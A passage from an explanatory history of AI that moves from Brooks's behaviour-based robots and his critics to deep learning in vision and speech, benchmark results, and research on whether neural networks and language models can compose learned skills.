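By 1997 Brooks was working on Cog, a robot the size and shape of a person. When Cog detected a sound, its eyes jumped towards the source and its head followed until the eyes were roughly centred again. In *The Deep Question*, Brooks said this made the robot seem eerily human even to the students who had designed it. On one videotape, Cog and the student Cynthia Ferrell appeared to take turns picking up a whiteboard eraser and putting it down, although nobody had programmed Cog to take turns.

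Brooks attributed the skill to Ferrell rather than to Cog. He thought she had unconsciously fitted her actions around the robot's simple movements, as a mother does with a small child. Braitenberg had warned about observers who see too much in a machine, and Ferrell was also supplying part of the behaviour she observed. An experimenter could have measured how much she contributed by asking her to pause at random and counting how often Cog waited for her.

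### Cans, cups and concepts

In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (1991), the cognitive scientist David Kirsh challenged the view, which he attributed to Brooks, that about 97 percent of human activity needs no concepts. Kirsh used "concept" to mean roughly the ability to recognise a feature that several things share and to consider whether other things have it too. Someone with the concept of red can apply it to apples and paint, and can imagine a red door.

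Kirsh granted that people can do a surprising amount without concepts. In a jigsaw puzzle, the shapes of the gap and the piece show whether the piece fits, and people don't need to plan ahead because a correct move never spoils a later one. Reflexes may also be enough for pouring and stirring tea, but a host serving guests first has to work out how many cups to lay out and how to arrange them so they can be carried safely to the parlour. Not all the information needed for this is in view. Kirsh expected the same difficulty wherever people have to predict what others will do, prepare for distant events or follow advice. Someone who hears that a friend has broken his legs, for example, will expect to see him on crutches, and no reflex to his usual appearance could explain that expectation.

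Kirsh's most practical objection was that the builder would have to add a new layer for each kind of object. If a robot recognises a cola can by a streak of red and a shiny round surface, those features will not help it pick up a coffee cup. A household robot that had to do 20 things with each of 50 kinds of object would need 1,000 separate reflexes. If it could combine what it knew about each object with what it knew about each action, 70 pieces of knowledge might be enough. Kirsh argued that the robot needs representations that capture what cans and cups have in common, even though they look different.

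Brooks had already answered such objections in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*. He thought dismissing his robots for what they couldn't yet do was as unfair as saying that an elephant has no intelligence worth studying because it doesn't play chess. He also pointed out that nobody complains that a medical program can't climb mountains. But he admitted that he hoped to explain all of intelligence this way, so he was asking for more time rather than claiming that the missing abilities didn't matter.

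Brooks had a better answer in a robot called Toto, which could make a map. When Toto detected a new landmark, such as a wall or a corridor, an unused group of machines became the marker for that place and formed links to the markers for neighbouring places. When someone chose a destination by pressing a button, a signal spread from its marker along the links and guided the robot there. Toto could therefore head for a place that its sensors could not detect at the time, which Kirsh had thought difficult for reflexes alone. But its markers were useful only for navigation. Kirsh had already noted that signals in Brooks's robots corresponded to things in the world, but he objected that the robots lacked a way to recombine those signals for new purposes.

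Kirsh would have been wrong if a builder could have extended Herbert from cans to cups, plates and hats with fewer new reflexes each time. Brooks himself said that getting more than about a dozen behaviours to cooperate was an unsolved problem, as was building new ones automatically. In *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures*, he conceded that nothing anyone had built came close to what many people hoped for.

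Other researchers tried to combine the strengths of both approaches by putting a conventional reasoning program on top of Brooks-style reflexes. Brooks objected that this only postponed the problems caused by the reasoning program's limits. By 1997 he acknowledged that the combination had become standard, but he still wanted to build everything from the bottom up.

### What a one-year-old can do

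Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that programmers had found it fairly easy to make computers play draughts or solve intelligence-test problems as well as an adult, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive things and move around. This observation, later known as Moravec's paradox, posed a problem for Turing's 1948 inference, which began with the eye, the ear and the limbs.

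Moravec explained it by evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is very recent, so people find perception easy only because their brains are so good at it. Brooks used the same history to defend his own approach, noting that insects appeared about 450 million years ago and people 2.5 million years ago, while writing is less than 5,000 years old. He concluded that language and reason must be fairly simple once a creature can move about, sense its surroundings and stay alive.

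The time something took to evolve is a poor measure of how hard it is to build, because one unlikely step may have taken a long time to occur. Kirsh drew almost the opposite lesson from the same dates, that human abilities grew quickly because language let people store what they had learned and pass it on. Brooks considered a similar argument, that symbols were the key invention and engineers could start with them. He rejected it because robots that relied on symbols had performed worse than his own, but those robots had mostly been trying to get around rooms, which is a weak test of reasoning.

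The paradox also compares a small part of adult reasoning with almost all of a child's perception. A draughts program receives the position of every piece as symbols, and its programmer has decided in advance what counts as a move. Nobody had written a program that could organise a tea party as an adult can. Brooks suggests in *Beyond Computation* (2002) that early researchers chose chess and theorem-proving because technically educated people found them difficult, and paid little attention to vision because everyone could see.

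Moravec thought that robots fell short mainly because computers were too slow. Brooks was less sure.

### Brooks's four explanations

Brooks's doubts came from his own results. In 1997 he said he had spent about 15 years building machines without central control. They worked, he said, but neither his robots nor anyone else's lifelike systems were nearly as robust as living things. In a 2001 essay in *Nature*, he considered four possible explanations for this shortfall: wrong settings, too little complexity, too little computing power or a missing principle.

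Brooks doubted that wrong settings were the problem. Neural networks might have needed five layers of artificial neurons instead of the standard three, or simulated evolution might have needed populations of 100,000 when most researchers used a thousand or fewer. But he expected that somebody would have stumbled on a much better combination by then, and that theorists would have explained it and made rapid progress. His argument holds only if researchers had enough computing power to try the better settings. A population of 100,000 takes a hundred times as much computing as a population of 1,000, so a good setting could have gone unnoticed for years because nobody had a fast enough machine. Neural networks with many more layers later became the basis of machine vision.

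He also thought it unlikely that the models were just too simple. That would mean researchers already had all the necessary ideas and components and only had to put enough of them together. He doubted this could be true of so many different aspects of biology at once. But if all the models ran on similar computers, the same limit on speed could have kept them all too small.

Brooks did not dismiss a lack of computing power as unlikely. After losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov said the computer had played as though it had a plan. According to Brooks, Deep Blue had no strategic planning, and its old method seemed different in kind only because it ran faster.

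Brooks also explained why researchers had hardly tested this possibility. He wrote that from about 1975 to the early 1990s, improvements in chips mostly went into giving each person a computer, so the computing power available to an individual scientist barely changed. If that power then doubled every 18 months, it had grown about 64-fold by the time he wrote. That increase was too small to rule out a shortage of computing power, since the models might need thousands of times more.

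One shortage can also hide the benefit of fixing another. A network with more layers might work only if it also had a faster computer and far more examples to learn from. To rule out the ordinary explanations, researchers would have had to remove the shortages together, and nobody in 2001 had the means to do that.

Brooks thought that if something was missing, there were two possibilities, one of which was "new stuff", an ingredient of living things that scientists did not yet recognise. He gave Roger Penrose's quantum effects in nerve cells as a weak form of this, because they would not require anything outside existing physics. The philosopher David Chalmers had proposed a stronger form, a fundamental new property of the physical world. But Brooks cited both as explanations of consciousness, and a robot could find its way around a kitchen without being conscious. They would explain robots'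 poor performance only if performance depended on the same ingredient as consciousness.

The other form was "new mathematics", a way of describing living systems that would need no new physics. In *Beyond Computation*, Brooks compared the situation with astronomy before calculus, when astronomers could describe the planets' movements using geometry but had no really good model of them. He suspected that researchers were at a similar stage in understanding how large numbers of parts interact. They might already know all the parts, and the missing principle might concern how the parts are organised.

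Brooks admitted that researchers had already tried catastrophe theory, chaos theory, dynamical systems and wavelets, and that none had improved their models as much as they hoped. He pointed to features of living matter that all of these left out. A cell membrane, for instance, constantly settles into the shape that minimises the forces between its molecules, which a computer can imitate only with a great deal of calculation. This example partly supports the explanation he was trying to get beyond, a lack of computing power, because a faster computer could do that calculation.

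Brooks's clearest suggestion was that visual perception might depend on an undiscovered organising principle, perhaps one no more mysterious than the idea of computation. Anyone who discovered it could build machines that separated objects from their background, understood facial expressions, distinguished living things from non-living ones and recognised objects in general. He said existing vision systems could do hardly any of this.

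Such a list makes his doubt easier to test than a general feeling that robots aren't lifelike. In 2002 Brooks said that computers could track faces and movement well but could not look at a table and pick out a cassette recorder or a pair of glasses, as a three-year-old can. By the mid-2010s computers could name both objects in a photograph, thanks to more training examples, faster hardware and a type of neural network already in use when he wrote.

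## Machines learn to hear and see, 2001–2026

The networks that learned to name the objects on Brooks's table descend from the threshold units of 1943. A modern unit still multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, but it usually outputs a number on a continuous scale instead of 0 or 1. One common type, the *rectifier*, outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Units that work side by side form a layer, and each layer passes its outputs to the next. Researchers call a network with many layers *deep*. A deep network is therefore a composition of functions, like f(g(h(x))) but with more functions.

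McCulloch and Pitts worked out their connections by hand. In *end-to-end learning*, a program adjusts the weights of all the layers together, using examples of inputs and desired outputs. Nobody decides in advance what a unit in a middle layer should detect.

### One correction by the chain rule

The smallest two-layer network has one unit in each layer. Suppose that the input x is 2, the first unit's weight a is 0.5, the second unit's weight b is 2.5, and the correct answer is 3. The forward pass works out the network's answer:

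h = max(0, a × x) = max(0, 0.5 × 2) = 1

y = b × h = 2.5 × 1 = 2.5

The answer is too low by 0.5. To correct it, the program must calculate how much each weight affects y. Raising b by a small amount raises y by the same amount, because h is 1. Raising a by a small amount raises h by twice as much, because x is 2, and y then rises by 2.5 times the change in h, so y changes five times as fast as a. This multiplication follows the chain rule of calculus, which gives the rate of change of a composed function as the product of the rates of its parts.

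Training usually aims to reduce half the square of the error, E = ½(y − 3)². Its rate of change with y is y − 3, or −0.5, so the rates for the two weights are:

- for b: −0.5 × 1 = −0.5
- for a: −0.5 × 2.5 × 2 = −2.5

Both derivatives are negative, so raising either weight reduces the error. With a step size of 0.04, the program adds 0.02 to b and 0.1 to a. The network now computes h = 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and y = 2.52 × 1.2 = 3.024, which is almost right.

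In a larger network a weight can affect the answer along many paths, so the program multiplies the rates along each path and adds the products. Working backwards from the output lets it reuse most of these products, so one backward pass takes only a few times as much computation as a forward pass, even with millions of weights. This procedure is called *backpropagation*, and gradient training repeats it over many examples.

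Gradient training gives a builder a direction in which to adjust every weight at once, even though the weights affect one another. This signal is similar to the clicks of Simon's faulty safe. Reddy's group had no such signal and had to build a complete speech system to judge each design choice. The 1943 units could not have provided one, because their output is all-or-nothing and a small change in a weight usually leaves it unchanged.

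A direction is less informative than a click, though, because it holds only for small changes. With a step size of 0.4 instead of 0.04, a would become 1.5, b would become 2.7 and the answer would be 8.1, much worse than before.

### The same detector everywhere

A photograph has so many pixels that connecting every unit to all of them wastes weights. *Convolution* avoids this by applying one small detector at every position. For example, a detector might cover a three-by-three square of pixels, with weights of −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right. If the left column is dark (0) and the right is bright (1), the weighted total is 3. If the square is evenly bright, the total is 0. The detector therefore responds to a vertical edge with its bright side on the right. In practice, training sets the weights.

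A 100-by-100-pixel image has 9,604 positions for a three-by-three-pixel square. A convolutional layer uses the same nine weights at all of them. A separate detector for each position would require about 86,000 weights in total, and connecting each unit to the whole image would require about 96 million. Because the weights are shared, what the network learns from an edge in one corner applies across the whole image.

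Each three-by-three detector in the second layer works on the outputs of the first, so it covers a five-by-five patch of the original pixels. A detector in the third layer covers seven by seven. Later layers can therefore respond to corners, then to an eye or a wheel. Many networks also use *pooling*, which keeps only the strongest or average response in each small neighbourhood, so that a slight shift of the object matters less.

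The idea was decades old by the time it succeeded. Brooks traces it to Kunihiko Fukushima, who published an early version for recognising hand-drawn characters in 1979. Fukushima was inspired by David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. Yann LeCun later trained similar networks with backpropagation.

### Why depth can help

Checking whether an odd number of 20 inputs are on takes far fewer units when a network combines the inputs in pairs. Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep*, proved a general result of this kind for continuous functions. They compared a deep network with a *shallow* one, which has a single layer of units between input and output. The number of units each needs grows roughly as follows:

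shallow: N ≈ ε^(−n/m)

deep: N ≈ (n − 1) × ε^(−2/m)

Here N is the number of units, n is the number of inputs, and ε is the largest error allowed for any input in the range. The smoothness m is the number of continuous derivatives the target function has. The formula for the deep network holds when the target function is a tree of smooth two-input functions and the network has the same layout.

With eight inputs, the tree has four functions at the bottom, two in the middle and one at the top, seven in all. If m is 2 and ε is 0.1, each function needs about 0.1^(−1) = 10 units, so the tree needs about 70. A shallow network needs about 0.1^(−4) = 10,000 units. These figures leave out constants that could be large, but the gap widens quickly as the number of inputs grows.

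| Inputs (m = 2, ε = 0.1) | Shallow | Deep |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10,000 | 70 |
| 16 | 100 million | 150 |
| 32 | 10¹⁶ | 310 |

The result requires smooth component functions because an error in one passes to the functions above it in the tree. *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025), a note that lists the language model GPT-5 as a co-author, gives a bound on how large the final error can get. Suppose ten functions run in sequence and each adds an error of at most 0.001. If none of them magnifies the error it receives, the final answer is off by at most 0.01. If each can double that error, the final answer can be off by about 1.02.

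The advantage shrinks as each piece takes more inputs. With d inputs per piece instead of two, the exponent becomes d/m, and there is no advantage for a function that mixes all eight inputs in one inseparable step. The advantage can also disappear when the network has the wrong layout. If the pixels of every photograph were scrambled in the same way, the pictures would contain as much information as before, but neighbouring pixels would no longer come from the same part of the scene, so local detectors would find few patterns.

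A shallow network needs the 10,000 units only for the hardest functions of a given smoothness. Some functions made of pairs are easy for it too, such as the sum of eight numbers. For others, mathematicians have proved that a shallow network needs far more units than a deep one. In a debate with the neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio and the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum, the physicist Max Tegmark gave the example of multiplying 512 numbers (Poggio, Tenenbaum and Tegmark (2016), in *On Compositionality*). A network can multiply them in pairs over nine layers, but a network with a single layer needs 2⁵¹² units, more than there are atoms in the universe.

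An experiment with small photographs also supported the theory. Poggio and colleagues trained two five-layer networks of local detectors, one with the usual shared weights and one with different weights at every position. Both did much better than networks in which every unit took input from the whole previous layer. They concluded that the main advantage of convolutional networks comes from processing the image locally, in stages, and that sharing the weights matters less.

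This explains machine vision only if recognising a cat is a function of the right kind. Tegmark argued that physics makes it likely. A million-pixel black-and-white image can take 2^1,000,000 forms, but nearly all of them look like noise, and the laws that produce real scenes are simple and mostly connect things to their neighbours. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) give a more general reason in *Position*. They use a standard translation of programs into circuits to show that every function a computer can compute efficiently is *compositionally sparse*, meaning that it breaks down into a reasonable number of pieces, each with only a few inputs. So if a computer can recognise a cat efficiently, a deep network of manageable size can do it too.

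That supports the possibility claim. The construction claim also requires finding the weights, which Danhofer and colleagues say their theorem doesn't provide. They cite a 1986 result by Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali. Under a standard assumption in cryptography, it shows that no practical method can learn some small circuits from examples of their inputs and outputs, much as someone can see many encrypted messages without being able to work out the key.

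The odd-or-even problem is a milder example. A network that has learned to take account of 19 of the 20 inputs is right only half the time, no better than guessing, so partial progress doesn't improve its accuracy. If the examples also include the correct result for each pair along the way, every step becomes easy to learn. Danhofer and colleagues show that this holds for any efficiently computable function whose intermediate results are available for training. They leave open whether gradient training can discover the intermediate steps without such help. Gradient training has worked well enough in vision and speech to suggest that the functions needed there are among the easier ones to learn, but nobody has proved why.

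### The turn in vision

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million hand-labelled images. From 2010 its creators ran an annual contest using 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. A program could make five guesses about each test picture, and it made an error if none matched the label. *Hand-designed features* in the table are measurements that researchers chose themselves, such as the directions of edges in each part of the picture.

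| Year | Winning approach | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Hand-designed features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Hand-designed features | 25.8% |
| 2012 | Convolutional network | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Several convolutional networks, averaged | 11.7% |
| 2014 | A deeper and wider convolutional network | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet, much deeper again | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

The figures for 2010 to 2014 come from the organisers' history, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), and the later ones from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). The organisers call 2012 a turning point. That year Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won with a network of 60 million weights, which they trained on graphics processors, chips that do many simple calculations at once. The runner-up, which still used hand-designed features, had an error rate of 26.2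 percent.

The contest comes close to a controlled test of Brooks's four explanations. All the teams had the same training images, so a difference in data can't explain the ten-point gap in 2012. When the Toronto team added more images from ImageNet, its error fell only from 16.4 to 15.3 percent. In the next five years, other teams cut the error by more than four-fifths, mostly by changing the networks. But the size of the training set still mattered, because the Toronto network had about 50 weights for every training image and would probably have memorised a far smaller set instead of learning what the images had in common.

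*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported an error of 4.94 percent, just below the 5.1 percent that the organisers had measured for one human annotator, who had practised on similar pictures before labelling 1,500. A second annotator had an error of 12 percent. Many human errors came from not knowing which of 120 dog breeds was in the picture, or from forgetting that a category existed. The paper warned that its result did not show that machines were better than people at recognising objects in general.

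### Telephone conversations

Speech researchers usually report the *word error rate*, which is the number of words a system got wrong, left out or added, divided by the number of words the speaker said. If someone says "put the red block down" and the system writes "put a red block", it has made two errors in five words, a word error rate of 40 percent.

For many years the hardest standard test was Switchboard, a set of recorded telephone calls between strangers. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) reported that the best error rates fell from 14 percent to 8.0, 6.6 and then 5.8 within a few years. Microsoft achieved the 5.8 percent rate, and *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reported that it was slightly lower than that of the professional transcribers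 tested. Saon's group at IBM then ran its own test, which included calls between friends and relatives from the CallHome set.

| Word error rate | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's system | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| IBM's best transcriber | 5.1% | 6.8% |

The two groups measured human accuracy differently. Microsoft included the recordings in a transcription company's regular weekly work, where one person transcribed and another corrected. IBM's transcribers knew the official guidelines, listened to each recording three or four times, and spent 12 to 14 minutes on each minute of audio before a senior colleague checked the result. IBM therefore came closer to measuring what people can do when they try, rather than the ordinary professional work that Microsoft measured. Because of such differences, *Comparing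 Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017) treats human accuracy on this task as variable.

CallHome is a more revealing test than Switchboard, where 36 of the 40 test speakers also appeared in the training data. Saon and colleagues say their models are very good at memorising speech patterns from that data, and only 15 of the roughly 1,975 hours of training recordings came from CallHome. Their system's error rate was nearly twice as high on CallHome's conversations between friends as on Switchboard, while their best transcriber's was a third higher.

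These systems were still built from separate parts. The Microsoft system used several networks to score sounds and others to score sequences of words, and combined the results. Like Harpy, it avoided examining every possible sentence. A first pass kept up to 500 candidates for each utterance, and slower, more accurate networks then ranked them. But its vocabulary had 30,500 words, well beyond the 10,000 that Reddy had thought practical for Harpy's design. It had also learned from text which words tend to follow which, so nobody had to list the sentences in advance.

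### Babble, other languages and a fourth stripe

Almost ten years later, commercial systems could still fail when people talked in the background. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested dictation systems on audiobook sentences played aloud in a room and recorded by a distant microphone. With several people talking in the background, error rates ranged from 38.7 to 94.9 percent, mostly because the systems left out words. Google's Gemini returned no text within 30 seconds for 67 of the 100 clips, and its error rate on the other 33 was 40.3 percent. If the clips were equally long, its overall error rate was about 80 percent, mostly from failing to answer rather than mishearing.

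Such scores don't show what the systems lack. A distant microphone loses information that two ears in the same room would have, so a fair comparison would ask people to transcribe the same recordings. If people made far fewer errors than the machines, researchers could add recordings with background voices to the training data in steps. A steady fall in the machines' errors would suggest a shortage of training data. If the errors levelled off well above the human rate, and larger networks and extra microphones didn't help, it would be more plausible that the systems lack a principle.

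Speech data is scarce for most of the world's languages. *mu-bench* (2026) notes that only about 18 percent of people speak English, while the recordings used to train and test leading systems remain overwhelmingly English. Large multilingual collections consist mostly of people reading aloud and contain much less conversation. The Open ASR Leaderboard is a public ranking meant to address how heavily such tests rely on short English clips, but another position paper, *Position* (2026), reports that its multilingual section covers only German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese. A good score on that section is therefore weak evidence of how well a system recognizes Quechua or Yoruba.

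Vision models had odder failures. In 2025 An Vo and colleagues tested leading vision-language models on altered versions of familiar things, such as a logo like Adidas's with a fourth stripe. The models counted correctly only about 17 percent of the time, apparently because they answered from memory of the usual picture. The models of 2026 are much stronger, so that figure is not a fixed limit. But it does show that a system can recognise thousands of categories and still fail to count four stripes, because recognising a familiar logo doesn't require counting.

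### Where learning starts

All of these systems learn from signals that have been processed to some extent. A *front end*, the first and usually hand-designed stage, turns the raw signal into the form that the learning system receives. Brooks describes a typical one for speech, which measures the microphone's signal 16,000 times a second, boosts the high frequencies that help to distinguish consonants, and cuts the recording into overlapping frames of about 25 milliseconds. It then calculates each frame's energy in a few dozen frequency bands, which are narrower at low frequencies, roughly as in human hearing. This might reduce a frame from 400 measurements to 40 numbers.

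The front end, which measures the energy in each frequency band, removes differences that rarely matter to a listener. If a steady tone of 1,000 hertz starts half a millisecond later, every measurement in the recording changes sign, but the tone sounds the same and the energy in each band hardly changes. Without the front end, the network would have to learn from examples that the two recordings are equivalent.

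Saon and colleagues at IBM found by accident how much a recogniser's accuracy can depend on its front end, which produces the description of the sound that the recogniser works from. They had improved their recogniser by adding information from a network trained end to end, then noticed that this network used a different description of the sound. When they gave that description directly to the ordinary recogniser, they got the same improvement, with the error rate falling from 7.7 to 7.2 percent on Switchboard and from 13.8 to 12.7 percent on CallHome. Both descriptions came from the same recordings, so neither contained anything absent from the original sound, but the second made some of the information easier to use.

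The front end for vision is simpler, and whether to call it a front end at all is a matter of taste. A camera sends its pixels one row after another, so in an image 1,000 pixels wide, a pixel and the one just below it are 1,000 places apart in the stream. Software puts them back into a grid and lines up the red, green and blue values. The Toronto network of 2012 learned directly from those colour values, without a program to find edges first. Brooks still denies that this is learning from raw data, because people supplied the grid and chose convolution, a method based on the assumptions that neighbouring pixels are related and that a cat looks the same wherever it appears.

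Brooks was answering Rich Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, who argued in 2019 that general methods that can use more computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Both have a point. Successful speech systems stopped using explicit models of individual speech sounds, and vision systems dropped the separate programs for lines, shapes and shading that had made up the MIT chain. But some human knowledge remained, in the front end and the layout of the network. Brooks also drew a conclusion about touch from these examples.

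In later systems, learning replaced much of that knowledge. In 2020 Alexei Baevski and colleagues at Facebook published wav2vec 2.0, whose first layers take in the raw sound wave and learn to do the job of the frequency bands. The network first trained on about 53,000 hours of untranscribed recordings by predicting hidden parts of the sound. With help from a separate language model, it then needed only ten minutes of transcribed speech to reach an error rate of 4.8 percent on clearly read English. But its designers still set each output of the first layers to cover 25 milliseconds of sound, the same length as a traditional frame.

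In the same year, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google introduced the vision transformer, which cuts a picture into squares of, for example, 16 by 16 pixels. From the first layer on, the network can combine information from any of the squares, so it has to learn which ones belong together. Trained only on the contest's images, it scored a few percentage points lower than comparable convolutional networks, but with up to 300 million images it did as well or better. Danhofer and colleagues suggest that transformers learn to concentrate on a few relevant inputs each time, and so learn the kind of sparse connections that are built into convolutional networks.

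So built-in structure and data can partly replace each other. With convolution, researchers did not need to collect hundreds of millions of pictures, which nobody could have done in 2001.

### Was anything missing?

Brooks doubted that wrong settings or small models were the problem, and the history of vision since then counts against that doubt. It does fit his suggestion that computers might be too slow. One of the networks in Microsoft's speech system had 49 layers of weights, whereas Brooks had wondered about five. Xiong and colleagues wrote that the basic structures of their networks had been known for a long time but had only recently become the best available.

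One reason nobody found better settings for vision sooner is that several shortages, including those of computing power and data, had to end together. If computing power doubled every 18 months, a computer in 2012 was about 160 times as fast as one in 2001, so training that took a week in 2012 would have taken about three years in 2001. ImageNet didn't exist in 2001 either. Someone who tried a deeper network then would probably have concluded, reasonably but wrongly, that depth didn't help.

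On another reading, researchers did find Brooks's missing principle, in convolution or gradient training. He had asked for a mathematical idea, no stranger than computation, that would let machines recognise objects in general, and both fit that description. The 2012 contest gives this reading some support, because programs with hand-designed features used the same pictures and scored ten points lower.

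Convolution is the weaker of the two candidates. The networks in Poggio's experiment did well without sharing their weights, and with enough pictures the vision transformer needed much less built-in knowledge of which parts of an image are near each other. Gradient training is harder to do without, because every network described here depends on it. But both ideas were in print well before 2001. If a missing principle has to be undiscovered, neither qualifies, and the better explanation is that researchers had the ideas but lacked the data and computers to show what those ideas could do.

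The theory of why depth helps is a better candidate for something undiscovered. Danhofer and colleagues call compositional sparsity a unifying principle. Computer scientists had long known that efficient computations break down into steps with few inputs each, but Poggio and colleagues did not begin publishing their theorems on how deep networks can exploit such a structure until 2015. Brooks might recognise this theory as the kind of new mathematics he had in mind, since it concerns how large numbers of parts combine. Engineers built working vision systems without it, much as people ride bicycles without Polanyi's formula, though it may help explain why those systems work.

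## Whether learned skills combine into new ones, 1988–2026

Backpropagation made neural networks popular as models of the mind in the 1980s. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn objected that such networks did not explain why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They called this property of thought *systematicity*. Only someone who had learned English from a phrase book might understand one of these sentences and not the other.

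### John loves Mary

They explained systematicity by saying that thoughts have parts, as sentences do. A mind that has symbols for John, Mary and loving, and a rule for ordering them, can form both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". A network might instead have a separate unit that becomes active for each thought. A builder could then leave out one unit without affecting the other, so nothing about networks as such guarantees that a system able to form one thought can also form the other.

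Spreading a thought over many units does not help by itself. Suppose a network represents John as the pair of numbers (1, 0) and Mary as (0, 1), and represents a sentence by adding up its people. Both sentences then come out as (1, 1), and the network can't tell who loves whom. Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist, proposed multiplying each person by a role before adding. If the lover's role is (1, 0) and the loved one's is (0, 1), multiplying every number in a person by every number in a role gives a small table for each sentence:

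| | "John loves Mary": lover | loved | "Mary loves John": lover | loved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mary | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The tables differ, and a network that can produce one has everything it needs to produce the other. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied that this showed only that a network *can* be systematic, and that a good theory of the mind should explain why people *must* be.

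That reply matters more to a psychologist than to an engineer, who needs only a training method that reliably produces networks able to recombine what they learn. So for the construction claim, the challenge becomes an experimental question of whether a network that learns some combinations of familiar parts can handle the rest.

### Jump twice

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tried this in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018). They trained networks to turn simple commands into actions, so that "jump twice" became JUMP JUMP and "walk left" became a left turn followed by a step. After training on a random four-fifths of the roughly 20,000 possible commands, the networks got more than 99 percent of the rest right.

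Lake and Baroni then trained the networks on "jump" only by itself, along with every kind of command for walking, running and looking. A person who knows "walk twice" and "jump" can work out "jump twice" at once. The networks got at most about 1 percent of such commands right. They also did badly on commands that needed longer sequences of actions than any in training. They had scored high on the random test because its new commands closely resembled old ones.

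Five years later, Lake and Baroni published a much better result in *Human-like Systematic Generalization through a Meta-Learning Neural Network* (2023). They trained an ordinary network on a long series of tiny invented languages, which used the same words with different meanings. Memorising the meanings therefore didn't help, and the network could do well only by working out each word's meaning from a few examples and combining it with the others. In a test where "dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" might mean "three times", it gave the expected answer a little over 80 percent of the time, about as often as people did.

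The network had learned to combine words through practice rather than from a built-in rule, and the skill didn't automatically extend to kinds of combination it had not practised. Fodor and Pylyshyn could fairly say that there was still no guarantee that it would. But different training removed much of the 2018 failure, so that failure was not evidence of a permanent limit of networks.

### A limit on a single layer

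Language models such as GPT use the *transformer*, the design on which the vision transformer is based. They split text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and represent each as a list of numbers. In an *attention* layer, each token's new list is a weighted average of information from the tokens before it. The layer computes several such averages in parallel, in units called heads.

In *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024), Binghui Peng, Srini Narayanan and Christos Papadimitriou proved that one such layer cannot reliably compose two functions if their tables are large enough. Suppose a text lists everyone's mother and birthplace, then ends with the question "Where was Ann's mother born?" The answer is f(g(x)), where x is Ann, g gives the mother and f gives the birthplace. If Ann's mother is Beth, the layer has to bring Beth's birthplace to the last token of the question.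 But it computes that token's weights before anything has connected Beth with Ann, so it can't single out the right line of the birthplace table. To answer reliably, it would have to bring over the whole table.

A table that assigns one of n values to each of n people takes about n × log₂ n bits. A layer with H heads, each returning d numbers of p bits, can deliver roughly H × (d + 1) × p bits, where the extra 1 allows for the total of the weights. The layer must therefore make mistakes on some tables if:

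n × log₂ n > H × (d + 1) × p

With 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the layer can deliver 66,048 bits. A table of about 5,340 people requires more than that.

Real models have dozens of layers, so one layer can find Beth and a later one can find her birthplace. The theorem doesn't rule that out. But the number of layers is fixed, and a question can always require more steps than the layers can perform.

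Writing out intermediate steps changes this. If the model first writes "Ann's mother is Beth", Beth's name becomes part of its input, and finding her birthplace takes only one more lookup. The same layer can do both lookups because its output returns as input, as in the egg gripper's feedback loop. The model must select the right steps, and each one takes time to write. Peng and his co-authors proved that a single layer may need a great many steps for a long chain of functions.

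### Two string functions and a mirror

Developers teach models to write useful steps largely through *reinforcement learning*. A model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the better attempts more likely. The experiments described below mostly use versions of a method that gives attempt i the score

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average r) / standard deviation of r

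where the reward r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, each correct one scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, every attempt equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Researchers disagreed about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. Some argued that it only makes the model more likely to give answers it could already give, because the original model often does as well when it gets hundreds of attempts at each problem. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with skills that no model could have learned beforehand.

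They wrote 25 functions that alter a string of letters, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. One removes repeated neighbouring letters, so "tihess" becomes "tihes". Another adds the string's mirror image to its end. As with John and Mary, the order changes the result. Removing repeats from "tihess" and then mirroring gives "tihessehit", while mirroring first and then removing repeats gives "tihesehit".

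In the first stage, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model from Meta, learned what each function did. It produced solutions with the definitions in view, and then trained on its correct solutions with the definitions removed. In the second stage it saw only the names. Yuan and colleagues divided the functions into two groups, trained the model on problems from one group and tested it on combinations from the other. They compared three kinds of second-stage training:

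| Second stage | Accuracy on two functions | Accuracy on three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Under 25% | Near zero |
| Copying its own correct solutions to pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

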